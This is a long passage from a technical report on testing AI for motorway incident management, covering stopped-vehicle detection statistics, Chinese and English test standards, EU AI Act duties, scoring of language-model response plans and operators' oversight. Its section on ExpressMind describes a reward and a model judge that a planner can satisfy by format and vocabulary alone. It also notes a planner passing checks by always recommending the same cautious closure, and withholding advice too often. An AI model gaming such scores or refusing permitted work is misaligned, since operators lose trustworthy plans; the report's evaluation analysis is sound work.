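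The 88% for 2025 covers only the 786 stopped vehicles that the radar detected, out of 926. About 692 vehicles had a timely alert, which is 75% of all 926. The other quarter had either a late alert or none.

The system met its national targets every year while this share fell from 82% to 75%. Part of the fall may reflect which schemes the company tested, since roadworks kept more than half of the schemes out of the 2024 test. But in 2025 the system detected only 49 of 64 vehicles (77%) on the M20 between junctions 3 and 5, one of the three pilot schemes for the software fix.

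Whether 75% is a failure depends on the wording of the requirement. The specification that ORR quoted in 2022 defines the detection rate as the share of events correctly reported "within the performance limits". If 20 seconds is one of those limits, the system missed its 80% target in both 2024 and 2025. National Highways treats detection and average time as separate targets, and the system passed under that reading. Separate targets are a better guide to harm, as the previous section explains, but a contract should state which reading applies before testing begins.

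An average detection time can also hide a few very late alerts. On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar detected 13 of 16 vehicles, ten of them within 20 seconds. The average was still 47.5 seconds, so the other three alerts must have taken well over two minutes on average.

The detection rate also combines stops in live lanes with stops in emergency areas, where a stopped vehicle is at less risk. In the 2023 test, 80% of the events were in emergency areas. National Highways reported a detection rate of 89% in both places, but only 112 events were in live lanes, so the true rate there could plausibly have been between 82% and 94%.

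### How much one day of footage can show

In 2025, six of the 25 schemes missed the target for detection, two missed the target for false discoveries and five missed the target for time to detect. ORR advises caution in interpreting these results because one day on one scheme yields few events. A confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, shows how uncertain that result is.

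On part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 vehicles, or 76%. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 88%, so the scheme could be far below the target or comfortably above it. The national result of 786 out of 926 has a much narrower interval, 82% to 87%, so the network as a whole very probably meets the target for the kind of event the test counts.

Chance alone could explain why most of the six schemes scored below 80%. If every scheme had a true detection rate of 85%, about five of the 25 would still score below 80% in a one-day test. A road operator that investigated only the schemes below 80% would therefore investigate some that had an unlucky day and overlook some weak ones that passed by chance.

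This part of the M1 has also now missed the target three years in a row. The system there detected 18 of 26 vehicles in 2024, which brings the total for the last two years to 40 of 55, or 73%. The interval is still wide, from 60% to 83%. National Highways attributed the first two misses to separate equipment faults, which it says it fixed. If it did, the pooled figure mixes results from a faulty system and a repaired one, and only new data can show whether the repaired system meets the target.

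If the true rate is 76%, the company would need about 440 events, or 15 days of footage at 29 events a day, for an even chance that the interval excludes 80%. For a four-in-five chance, it would need about 820 events, or four weeks of footage.

These calculations are optimistic because they treat each event as independent. One broken radar can miss every vehicle on its stretch that day, and events on the same day share the same weather. The road operator would learn more from 15 days spread over a year than from 15 consecutive days in June.

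A buyer also has to decide whether the uncertainty in a small sample should count for or against the supplier. National Highways compares the measured rate with the 80% target, so a scheme with 29 events passes if the radar detects 24. A buyer who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 80% would require 28 out of 29. Requiring 95% confidence is too strict for a one-day check because it would fail most good systems, but it is reasonable for acceptance tests in which the supplier can collect more data.

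For a specific danger such as an unlit lorry at night, a small test can still be useful. If a system detects 14 such lorries out of 14, the buyer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 80% of them. If it misses one, the same confidence requires 21 detections out of 22. The independent reviewers accepted that nobody can close a motorway just to run this test. A road operator could combine night-time stops from several schemes, or stage some while a carriageway is already closed for maintenance.

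### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a control centre has 1,000 cameras and each gives one false alarm every ten days, a rate of 0.1 per camera per day. The centre then receives 100 false alarms a day. If 20 vehicles a day stop in live lanes and the system detects 85% of them, the centre also receives 17 correct alarms a day. The false discovery rate is therefore 100 out of 117, or 85%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often vehicles really stop.

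| Real stops per day | False alarms per camera per day | Correct alarms | False alarms | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 17 | 100 | 85% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 170 | 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 17 | 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 17 | 3 | 15% |

With 20 stops a day, even a 15% false discovery rate would require each camera to give no more than about one false alarm every 11 months. Detecting more stopped vehicles would hardly help. If the system in the first row detected every one, its false discovery rate would fall only from 85% to 83%.

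The same detector can meet an accuracy threshold on a busy motorway and miss it on a quiet one, so a supplier's result from another road or country does not transfer directly. The share of alarms that are false can also change during the day. At night, there are fewer vehicles that could stop, but headlights and shadows may still trigger false alarms. A night-shift operator could therefore see mostly false alarms from a system whose daily average meets the target.

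The English false discovery rate of 5% or 6% is low partly because one stopped vehicle can trigger several alerts, each of which counts as correct. In 2024 the radar produced about 780 correct alerts for the 408 events it detected, along with 49 false alerts. Counting each event once raises the false discovery rate from 6% to 11%. The higher rate is closer to the operator's experience, because the control-centre software presents only one alarm for each location.

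Stops in emergency areas have a similar effect. Suppose 6 of 100 alarms are false, and a fifth of the 94 correct alarms, about 19, are for live lanes. If all six false alarms were also for live lanes, the false discovery rate for live lanes would be 6 out of 25, or 24%. The real split may be less extreme, but a road operator that closes lanes in response to these alarms should ask for a separate live-lane figure.

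### Chinese standards and tunnel tests

China's national standard for camera-based detectors is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Video traffic incident detector* (2025), numbered GB/T 28789-2025. It replaced the 2012 edition on 1 January 2026 and changes the required detection rate, the distance over which a detector must work and the test methods. It also covers detectors that combine video with laser or radar, and adds rules for sampling products and deciding whether they pass. A certificate issued under the 2012 edition does not show compliance with the current one, so a contract should name the edition year.

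A detection rate applies only within a stated range. In *Effective Detection Range of Expressway Traffic Incidents Based on Picture Identification and Tracking Technology*, Fang, Sun and Chen (2011) calculated how far a camera could reliably detect a stopped car and checked the result by experiment. They put the distance at about 500 m and rejected the common claim of more than 1,000 m. All three names also appear among the drafters of the 2025 standard. Cameras have improved since 2011, but range still limits detection. If cameras stand 1 km apart, all facing the same way, and each detects 98% of vehicles within 500 m and none beyond, the system detects only 49% overall.

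Tunnels are easier to cover because they are lit and have fixed cameras at regular intervals, so test targets can be stricter. An example is the Guangdong Highway Society's *Test code of practice for video detection system of traffic incident in expressway tunnel*, a consultation draft from 2023. Its drafters include road companies, a testing company and the camera manufacturer Hikvision. It proposes these limits:

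| Event | Missed events, at most | Correct alarms, at least | Time to alarm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, pedestrian or motorcycle | 2% | 95% | 10 seconds |
| Congestion | 2% | 90% | 30 seconds |
| Object on the road | 2% | 85% | 60 seconds |
| Smoke | 2% | 90% | 90 seconds |

For stopped vehicles, the draft's limits amount to a detection rate of at least 98% and a false discovery rate of at most 5%, compared with 80% and 15% in England. The draft also counts repeated alarms as incorrect, which the English method does not. Its limit for smoke is less strict, allowing 90 seconds when European authorities expect operators to learn of a tunnel incident within one minute. If a lorry caught fire inside a tunnel, the stopped-vehicle alarm would probably be more useful than the smoke alarm.

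The draft sets out three rounds of testing. Testers first stage at least 50 events of each type in a test tunnel or a closed section. Next, at least three suppliers run their systems side by side in a working tunnel for at least 12 months. After installation, people check at least 15 hours of recorded video a month.

Fifty staged events are too few to prove a 98% detection rate. A system that detects only 95% of vehicles has a 28% chance of passing, which requires missing no more than one of the 50. To show a 98% rate with 95% confidence, a system would have to detect 149 vehicles without a miss. The staged events also take place in good light, with at least 50 lux in the tunnel, and preferably not in fog or thunderstorms.

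A year-long test in a working tunnel is much stronger than a one-day test because it covers every season and uses real incidents. Its weakness is that testers treat the combined correct alarms from all the suppliers as the total number of real events, which leaves out any vehicle that every system misses. Systems that watch similar images could well miss the same vehicle, such as a dark lorry. Suppose 100 vehicles stop, all the systems miss the same five, and one system detects 94 of the other 95. That system's measured miss rate would be about 1%, when its true rate was 6%.

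Like the English method, the monthly check of recorded video can find such vehicles. But the draft recommends checking peak hours, when operators are more likely to learn of a stopped vehicle from the queue behind it. Some of the 15 hours should be from the night.

The draft defines accuracy as correct alarms divided by all alarms, but the explanation of its formula divides correct alarms by incorrect ones. This error would matter in a contract, because a system could reach 95% by the second calculation when more than half of its alarms were wrong.

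### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

If an alarm is high-risk under the AI Act, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The article sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false discovery rate or time limit. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so a detection rate of 80% might be acceptable for an additional alarm on a well-watched road but too low for the only alarm on an unlit one.

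The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. This stops the provider from choosing a threshold after seeing the test results, but it can still choose a flattering measure, such as the share of one-minute decisions that were correct. On a quiet road, that share could exceed 99.9% even if the system never raised an alarm.

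A road operator can close this gap in its tender by asking for:

- the number of events and detections, as well as the percentage
- separate results for night, bad weather, heavy vehicles and live lanes
- the false discovery rate on a road with a similar number of stops
- the share of all stopped vehicles detected within the time limit
- the number of events and alarms excluded from the test, and the reasons

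Robustness means the system keeps working acceptably despite errors, faults and changes in its surroundings. For roadside cameras, these include rain on the lens, a frozen image and someone moving the camera. The Act mentions backup systems as one solution. It also requires safeguards for systems that continue to learn in service, because their own output can distort later training data. If operators dismiss correct alarms during a busy shift and the software trains on those dismissals, it could learn to ignore real vehicles. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks such as tampering with the training data or designing an image to cause the model to make errors.

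In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy and robustness, but suppliers still have no harmonised standard on either. A general standard for high-risk AI would probably cover how to choose, measure and report accuracy, without setting the share of stopped lorries that a motorway alarm must detect.

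## Testing the quality of recommended response plans

A tester can check camera footage to see whether the vehicle behind an alarm really stopped, but no such record exists for a recommended response plan. Researchers therefore compare plans with a manual, past responses or other texts, and a dangerous plan can score well on all three.

### Why a plan is harder to score than an alarm

One incident may have several acceptable plans, so a test that allows only one right answer would mark down safe alternatives. For the lorry with the flammable load, an operator could close the carriageway at the previous junction or stop traffic a kilometre upstream, and either could be safe. Acceptable plans also differ between places because, as *IncidentResponseGPT* (2024) points out, regions have their own response guidelines.

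Recommended plans can be compared with what operators did in similar incidents, but a match does not prove that a plan is correct. Italian operators' responses are inconsistent, and an evaluation by the Louisiana Transportation Research Center (2025) found several communication gaps in Louisiana agencies' incident response. A planner that copied such practice would repeat its faults and still score well when tested against the same records.

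Outcomes rarely show whether a plan was good either. On 11 July 2026, Beijing and Hebei closed a mountain section of the G45 expressway after a red rainstorm warning. According to China's Ministry of Transport (2026), nobody was stranded or hurt, inspectors found nothing wrong with the road the next morning, and it reopened after 12 hours. The closure may well have been right given the warning, but nobody knows what would have happened if the road had stayed open. A bad plan can also end well. For example, stopping oncoming traffic beside the lorry causes no queue in the tunnel if only two cars are approaching at 02:10.

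A simulator can run several plans on the same incident. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) did this for a language model that adjusts city traffic lights around an incident, and average delay fell 14%, from 215.88 to 185.28 seconds. The researchers also inspected the settings and found that the model still gave weight to blocked lanes when it had no reference examples to consult. Simulated delay is a reasonable measure for traffic lights, but in the lorry incident, the plan with the least delay might keep traffic moving past a fuel leak.

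### Comparing plans with a manual

Cercola and colleagues tested two designs on past events from Autostrade per l'Italia. In one, a language model handles the conversation with the operator, and an optimiser (software that searches for the best option) chooses actions using the company's incident reports. In the other, the language model GPT-4o mini produces the plan on its own from the operators' manual. For each category of incident, the researchers used 50 events the system had already seen and 50 it had not.

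The plans were scored by their cosine similarity to the manual. This method represents each plan as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists align, with 1 as a perfect match. The score ignores the order of the actions. For an incident involving a lorry in a tunnel, a plan might stop opposite traffic at the far end of the tunnel and then close the road beside the lorry. Reversing these steps would give the same score, although closing the road first could fill the tunnel with vehicles. A recommendation to take no action also gets a lower score, even when it is the right advice.

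Cercola and colleagues then made small changes to the input and checked whether the plans stayed consistent. They conclude that the design with the optimiser is more reliable and better suited to critical uses. They plot the scores without stating the values, so a buyer cannot easily tell how large the advantage was.

The result is a good reason to consider having conventional software choose the actions, but it is weaker evidence that the plans are safe. A planner can be consistently wrong, and a manual that often does not fit the incident is a doubtful standard for judging plans.

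### Comparing plans with past responses

In *Automated Traffic Incident Response Plans using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues (2025) compared plans from several language models with the responses to 200 incidents on California freeways in February 2023. After studying about 1,000 incident reports, they listed 21 possible actions, such as closing lanes, requesting a tow truck, and evacuating or securing the scene. Each plan became a row of ones and zeros showing which actions it included. The score was the Hamming distance, the number of places where the model's row differed from the reference row.

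The table gives their results for six models. The last row, calculated from their published averages, shows the score of a planner that never recommends anything.

| Planner | Average differences per incident | Missed actions | Unnecessary actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 2.96 | 356 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 372 | 225 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.52 | 302 | 403 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.99 | 253 | 745 |
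| o1-mini | 6.68 | 157 | 1,180 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.39 | 132 | 1,547 |
| No advice at all | 3.87 | about 774 | 0 |

A planner that recommended nothing would score better than three of the six models. The reference contains only about four actions per incident, so most entries are zero. A planner therefore scores better by recommending nothing than by recommending actions that might be unnecessary.

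The researchers also combined models by majority vote. Their best combination, of four models, matched 88.2% of the entries, while an empty plan would match about 82%. The combination missed an average of 1.81 of the 3.87 reference actions per incident, or 47%. An action needed three of the four votes to be included, and this stricter vote produces shorter plans, which probably explains part of the high score.

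The total also doesn't show which actions are missing. "Evacuate or secure" appears in 92 of the 200 reference plans, but Grok 2, the model with the best individual score, never recommended it. Failing to evacuate people counts the same in this scoring as an unnecessary message on a road sign.

The reference rows also contain errors. They were partly inferred from short log entries, and one row includes a request for animal control because a caller reported a "blanket or animal" in the road. The published averages add up to 22 actions instead of 21, apparently because the request for a hazardous materials team appears under two spellings.

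These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably miss fewer actions, but the measure would still not show where a plan closes lanes. The list has only one entry for closing lanes, so a plan that stops traffic before the tunnel and one that stops it beside the lorry produce the same row. Each incident also needs more than one run, because Grigorev and colleagues found that all the models gave different answers when asked again, and that answers covered from 6 to 32 actions.

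### What ExpressMind learned to write

*ExpressMind* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for expressway operation. The researchers, one of whom works for the expressway company Shandong Hi-speed Group, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an openly available model, on expressway laws, policies and textbooks. For response plans, they used 1,786 reasoning samples based on real incident reports from Shandong. Each sample has four stages: the incident description, its causes, the response, and an evaluation of the response.

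The last step was reinforcement learning. For each incident the model writes 16 candidate answers, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The formula is a weighted sum:

Reward = λ₁ × structure + λ₂ × vocabulary + λ₃ × similarity

The weights λ set how much each term counts. What the model learns about safe response depends on what these terms can measure.

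The structure term gives an answer one point for each of the four stage headings, or nothing if the headings are in the wrong order. This encourages the model to describe the incident before proposing a response, which makes the answer easier to follow. But the term checks only the order of the headings, so an answer that sends a recovery crew to the lorry before anyone has identified its load can earn all four points.

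The vocabulary term measures how much of each stage consists of expert terms. The researchers took these terms from more than 500 emergency plans and national standards, then filtered them by hand. Examples for the response stage are "upstream interception" and "remote diversion". A penalty applies if an earlier version of the model assigns the text too low a probability, which discourages bare lists of keywords. The vocabulary term can reward professional language, but it does not measure whether the language fits the incident. "Upstream interception" earns the same credit whether the plan stops traffic before the tunnel, stops it just after the tunnel, or says that no interception is necessary.

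The similarity term compares the causes and the response with reference texts. The training software retrieves the five most similar past cases and takes the cosine similarity in meaning to the closest one. Using the closest case is sensible because there can be more than one good answer. However, two plans that differ by one word, such as "northbound" instead of "southbound", can still score as nearly identical. The term also does not reward protecting the tunnel if the five retrieved cases involve burning lorries on open roads.

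None of the three reward terms penalizes dangerous actions. The model could still learn to plan safely from good examples, but the reward does not distinguish a safe plan from an unsafe one written in the same style.

### Plans graded by another model

Wang and colleagues report safety compliance scores of 8 to 9 out of 10 on the published test. According to their appendix, another language model assigned these scores. The appendix describes no grading by operators, police or fire officers. It names GPT-4o as the grader of short factual answers but does not name the model that judged safety compliance.

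The judge's definition of safety compliance is also narrow. It covers only whether the plan explicitly includes safe distances, protection at the scene and instructions to evacuate people. These checks are worthwhile, but a plan for the lorry could include all three and still close the opposite carriageway in the wrong place.

Two of the judge's other four criteria overlap with the training reward. "Preventive insight" means completing the four stages in order, and "cause depth" includes the correct use of professional terms. The model scored much better after reinforcement learning, and some of that gain must come from learning the format the judge scores.

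A high average score can also hide dangerous plans. The incident test has 300 cases. If 285 plans scored 9 and the other 15 scored 0 because they were dangerous, the average would be 8.55, which is within the published range, even though one plan in 20 would be unsafe.

Model-graded scores are common in this field. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Shenzhen University*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to grade computer-written emergency plans. It rated them 95.87% similar in quality to plans written by people. A grading model is cheap to run and can process thousands of plans, but both it and the model that wrote them may lack the same local information. If neither model has information about a tunnel one kilometre from an incident, the grader will not mark down a plan that fills the tunnel with traffic.

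ExpressMind is already in use in Shandong's expressway management system, the Cloud Brain, where the researchers report that it answers questions and generates response plans. A version that processes video saves ten seconds of footage when it detects an incident, then writes a report with recommended actions. The researchers do not report how often operators accept, change or reject the plans, or how many plans were unsafe. Deployment shows that a road operator found the system useful enough to install. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of this kind of AI, calls for more evidence before such systems get greater authority, including tests on new incidents, coverage of rare events and a measured benefit to operators.

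### Railway plans and other recent tests

Railways have stricter written procedures than roads, which should make plans easier to score. *Intelligent Generation Method of Railway Emergency Disposal Strategy* (Wang Xianghao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies the emergency, retrieves relevant rules and past cases, and has a language model write the response. In tests on 500 cases, covering faults such as damaged overhead lines and failed points, the system took an average of 9.6 seconds per plan, which would be fast enough for most decisions about the lorry.

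The plans scored 0.880 for faithfulness and 0.966 for relevance. Faithfulness is the share of a plan's factual statements that the retrieved text supports, so about 12% of the statements lacked support. To measure relevance, the software generates questions that the plan might answer and compares them with the original question. When several faults occurred together, relevance fell to 0.901.

Neither score measures safety. If the system retrieved the open-road rule for an incident near a tunnel, a plan that followed that rule exactly would still count as perfectly faithful. The dataset includes standard answers, but the researchers used them to test retrieval, not the finished plans.

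Text similarity can also miss an omitted step. Gao, Chen and Lu (2025) had language models reproduce 88 emergency procedures from a high-speed railway handbook. Their best setup scored 0.988 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. In one example, a smaller model left out a sub-step of step 7. Omitting one line from a long procedure barely changes such a score, even if the line is an instruction to stop the trains.

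Sheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, score a plan's actions separately from its wording. They trained models on 843 traffic plans for roadworks in Wisconsin. For each new plan, they measured recall, the share of the original plan's strategies that the model included, and precision, the share of the model's strategies that were in the original. The models tended to recommend too many strategies. For incident management, recall was 65% in one result, even though two standard strategies make up 95.3% of the entries in that part of the plans.

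This is a better measure than text similarity because it shows what is missing, but it still treats the original plan as correct. The data also contain few difficult projects. Only four of the 798 plans with a recorded type were for the largest and longest projects, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assess the models on these.

In *FireGround* (2026), a test using simulated house fires, AI systems that protected property and health about equally well differed substantially in how many people they evacuated, which supports reporting the most important result separately. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests how models plan disaster-response work, warns that its results can reveal a system's weaknesses but are not evidence that the system is ready for use. The same caution applies to the road studies.

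### Defining unsafe advice

A better test starts by identifying the ways a plan could hurt someone. The table lists five classes of unsafe advice for the lorry and shows what would happen to the plan's score under the Californian method.

| Class | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Reopen lane 1 while fuel is leaking | None, as the list has no such action |
| Missing action | Do not call the fire service | One extra difference |
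| Wrong order | Close the road beside the lorry, then stop traffic at the far end of the tunnel | None |
| Wrong place | Stop the opposite traffic between the tunnel and the lorry | None |
| Guess presented as fact | Say the load is harmless when nobody has identified it | None |

The road operator should write down what counts as unsafe before seeing any plans. Experts such as an experienced operator and a fire officer should then judge each plan separately and discuss their disagreements. They should also judge plans written by operators for the same incidents, without knowing which plans came from the AI. This gives the baseline that a risk assessment needs. If operators' own plans are unsafe in 3% of cases, an AI whose plans are unsafe in 1% could be an improvement.

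### Six tests for the lorry

**Forbidden actions.** No plan may leave traffic standing in the tunnel, send recovery staff to an unidentified load, or reopen a lane before someone has declared it safe. One violation fails the plan, whatever its other merits. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) uses a similar rule, giving a judge model a list of banned tools and objects and asking whether the plan uses any of them, directly or indirectly. For the lorry, an indirect violation could be a closure at a marker post just beyond the tunnel exit, which would leave traffic queuing inside the tunnel.

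Writing the prohibition into the planner's instructions is not enough. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models. Newer models may cope better, but the road operator should still test whether the planner obeys the prohibition.

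The mandatory actions are to warn approaching drivers, close the lorry's lane or carriageway, and tell the fire service about the load, the access lane and the wind direction. If the cordon includes the opposite carriageway, the plan must also involve the tunnel's control centre. Testers can find these requirements in law and local procedures. For example, a draft Beijing standard on emergencies in highway tunnels has separate parts on reporting an incident and the first rescue measures. Optional actions should not affect the result unless they cause harm or use resources that another incident needs.

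Only some steps in a response plan need a fixed order. The operator can phone the police and the fire service in either order if both calls take place within a minute. But the operator must stop traffic at the far end of the tunnel before closing the opposite carriageway beside the lorry. The test should therefore list the pairs of actions in which one must come first, and ignore the order of the rest.

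The planner should give each closure as a carriageway, a lane and a marker post, so that software can compare it with a map. An instruction such as "Close the road near the tunnel" should fail because two operators could carry it out differently. The tester should also move the lorry in the test incident to the other carriageway or the other side of the tunnel, and check that the planner moves the closures to match.

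**Consistency.** A driver might report "a tanker broken down just before the tunnel", while a traffic officer reports "HGV, lane 1, one kilometre south of the portal". If the facts are the same, the safety-critical actions should be too. Testers should also run each wording several times, because a planner that gives an unsafe plan one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run but only a 35% chance of passing all ten of ten runs.

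Disagreement between a model's answers is a useful warning sign. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) has a model propose several actions for a cyber incident and uses their consistency to judge whether it may have invented something. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety because all the answers may share an error. A planner could also pass a consistency check by recommending the same cautious closure every time, so testers should change facts that affect the correct response. For example, if a plan closes both carriageways because a lorry is carrying hazardous cargo, it should no longer do so when testers change the cargo to milk.

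Testers should remove one fact at a time from the incident report. If the carriageway is missing, for example, the planner should ask for it instead of guessing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calls this a missing critical parameter and lists it among eight situations in which an AI system should hold back. Another is a set of conflicting constraints, such as a cordon that blocks the only route the fire service can use.

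Withholding advice too often is also a fault, because the operator loses time. The planner should still recommend whatever does not depend on the missing fact. If the location is uncertain, it can suggest a 50 mph limit between the junctions while the operator searches. If a load is unidentified, it should still recommend treating the load as hazardous, in line with police guidance.

A plan counts as unsafe if it fails any of the six tests in a way that could hurt someone. Speed, clarity and traffic delay can have separate scores, but good scores on these must not compensate for an unsafe plan.

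### How many plans to test

Suppose the road operator wants to show that fewer than 1% of plans are unsafe. If the true rate were exactly 1%, each plan would have a 99% chance of being safe, and the chance of seeing no unsafe plan in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The planner therefore has to produce 299 plans, all of them safe. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit, which is 1% for 300 cases. The Italian study used 50 unseen events per category. Even if every plan had been safe, the exact formula would have shown only that the unsafe rate in a category was below about 6%. ExpressMind's 300 cases would have been just enough to test the 1% claim if people had counted the unsafe plans.

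To support the same claim, the tester needs 473 cases in total if one plan is unsafe and 628 if two are. The tester must choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each failure until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence too high.

The test is hard for suppliers to pass. A planner with a true rate of unsafe plans of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 safe plans in a row. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. A supplier with a good planner should therefore prefer a larger test that allows a few failures.

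A failure rate below 1% may still be too high. On a road with 100 stopped vehicles a month, it could mean almost one unsafe plan a month. To show a rate below 0.1%, the planner would need to produce 2,995 plans without a failure.

The calculation also applies only to the mix of incidents in the test. Suppose one incident in 500 involves a dangerous load near a tunnel, and the planner recommends an unsafe plan every time. A random sample of 299 incidents has a 55% chance of containing none of them, so the planner would probably pass. Even if a planner produced safe plans for three such incidents, its unsafe rate for that type could still be as high as 63%.

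Rare and severe incidents therefore need their own tests. Testing 299 cases for each of five dangerous types requires about 1,500 cases. That is feasible because testers can write the cases without staging incidents on a motorway. They should vary the vehicle loads, traffic, weather and available diversions, since 30 incidents in ten wordings each are not 300 independent cases. However, written cases cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

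Reviewers can also miss unsafe plans. If they catch only 80% of unsafe plans, the test requires 373 apparently safe plans instead of 299. The tester can estimate the share that reviewers catch by adding plans with known errors to the set, and should check a model the same way before relying on it as a judge. If the model catches all 50 planted errors, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of errors of that kind.

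Finally, the supplier must not have used the test cases to develop the planner. If it corrects the planner after a failure and runs the same 299 cases again, a perfect result shows only that the planner now handles those cases. The supplier then needs 299 new cases to support the 1% claim.

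## What human oversight requires of the operator

A planner that has passed every test will still sometimes be wrong, and in decision support the human operator has to notice the error before the signs change. A road operator that relies on this check needs to know what makes it work and how often it fails.

### Duties under the AI Act

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, here the road operator, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

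The Act does not specify what these duties look like in practice in a control centre. For each duty, the table suggests something an inspector could observe.

| Duty | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | The operator can point to stretches the cameras do not cover, and notices a failed data link in a drill |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Operators regularly meet planted errors in training and learn how many they missed |
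| Interpret the output correctly | Two operators who see the same screen give the same account of it, including which facts nobody has confirmed |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can reject a plan in one step and explain later |
| Intervene or stop the system | The operator can halt the planner in a drill |
| Competence and training | Each operator passes a simulator test, and repeats it after a major update |
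| Authority | Written procedures let the operator depart from a plan without asking a manager |
| Support | Someone else answers the phone while the operator checks a closure |

The provider has to enable operators to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, but an operator who is aware of it can still approve a wrong closure. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control centre, the context includes night staffing, which the provider does not control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective".

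Under Article 14, the system must be able to halt "in a safe state". If halting the planner cleared the signs, the lorry would lose its protection, so existing warnings and closures should stay in place until an operator removes them. Under Article 26, the road operator must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people, so someone on the night shift needs the authority to switch the planner off.

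### What a working check needs

An operator can catch a wrong plan only by using information that did not come from the planner. Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017), in *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*, fitted eye trackers to five operators in a working French control room. To locate an incident, some operators chose a nearby camera and looked for the vehicle, while others worked out the likely location on a schematic map and then chose a camera to confirm it. If the planner also supplies the location on the map, operators who start there are partly checking the plan against the planner's own information. They would still see a lorry on the camera, but they might not notice that the planner had labelled the wrong carriageway.

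People who are good at spotting wrong computer suggestions can still miss that the information on screen refers to different places. In *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, Morar (2018) asked three expert operators and 16 students to accept or challenge computer suggestions about traffic lights on motorway slip roads. Participants had to check that the suggestion was right and that all four panels on the screen referred to the same slip road. The experts and three of the students responded correctly in 97% to 100% of the 32 trials. The other 13 students were good at spotting wrong suggestions, but when the suggestion was right and the panels disagreed, they typically responded correctly in only one trial out of eight. Eye tracking of a few students suggested that the weaker ones concentrated on the panel that explained the suggestion and neglected the panels that only identified the slip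 road.

Three experts are too few to show that experience prevents this error, and the task was much simpler than managing an incident. Still, the result suggests that training should teach operators to confirm where a plan applies before judging whether it is a good plan.

An operator's authority is harder to establish than their skill. Starke and colleagues describe software that suggests response options as the operator fills in the incident log. The operator can accept the suggestion or choose another option, but cannot write a new sign message without approval from other agencies. James and colleagues interviewed staff at four European road authorities, who said operators follow set procedures, although Dutch operators choose lane closures themselves. If the procedure becomes "apply the recommended plan", even an operator with formal authority to reject a bad plan would break the rules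 by doing so.

The operator also needs enough spare attention. James and colleagues report that the control centre for the east of England has 9 to 12 operators by day and five at night. They share call handling, radio dispatch, signs and signals, and messages to the public. A night operator may have to check the lorry's plan while taking calls about it.

### A time budget for the lorry

The lorry stops at 02:10:00. According to National Highways' *SVD update letter to ORR* (2023), a radar alert must reach an operator within 30 seconds. The English target for setting signals is three minutes (180 seconds), assumed here to start when the alert arrives. Apart from the first row, the times below are illustrative.

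| Step | Seconds | Time since the lorry stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the operator | 30 | 30 |
| Operator notices and opens it | 10 | 40 |
| Finds the lorry on camera, confirms lane and carriageway | 35 | 75 |
| Looks for hazard markings, a leak or smoke | 20 | 95 |
| Reads the recommended plan | 20 | 115 |
| Compares each closure with the map and the tunnel | 40 | 155 |
| Phones the tunnel's control centre | 40 | 195 |
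| Sets the signals | 15 | 210 |

The steps take the whole 180 seconds. If a call from the fire service takes a minute, the operator either misses the target or leaves something out. Nobody would notice if the operator skipped the 20-second look at the load and the 40-second comparison with the map, whereas the signals will not change unless someone sets them, and a colleague would notice if nobody had phoned the tunnel. The comparison is the only step that would reveal a closure that leaves traffic standing in the tunnel.

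Approval becomes a formality when the operator accepts a plan in less time than a real check takes. Here, reading the plan and comparing it with the map takes 60 seconds, so an operator who accepts it after eight seconds has not done both. People can answer that fast, as in a second experiment by Morar, where students took a median of about six seconds to decide on a simple suggestion about one slip road. The road operator should find the minimum checking time for its own plans by timing experienced staff as they check properly, then search its logs for plans accepted faster than that.

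Without a working camera, the operator cannot check the alarm within the time budget. The control centre has to send a traffic officer to look, and the target arrival time in England is 10 minutes. An operator who must act sooner has to rely on the alarm alone.

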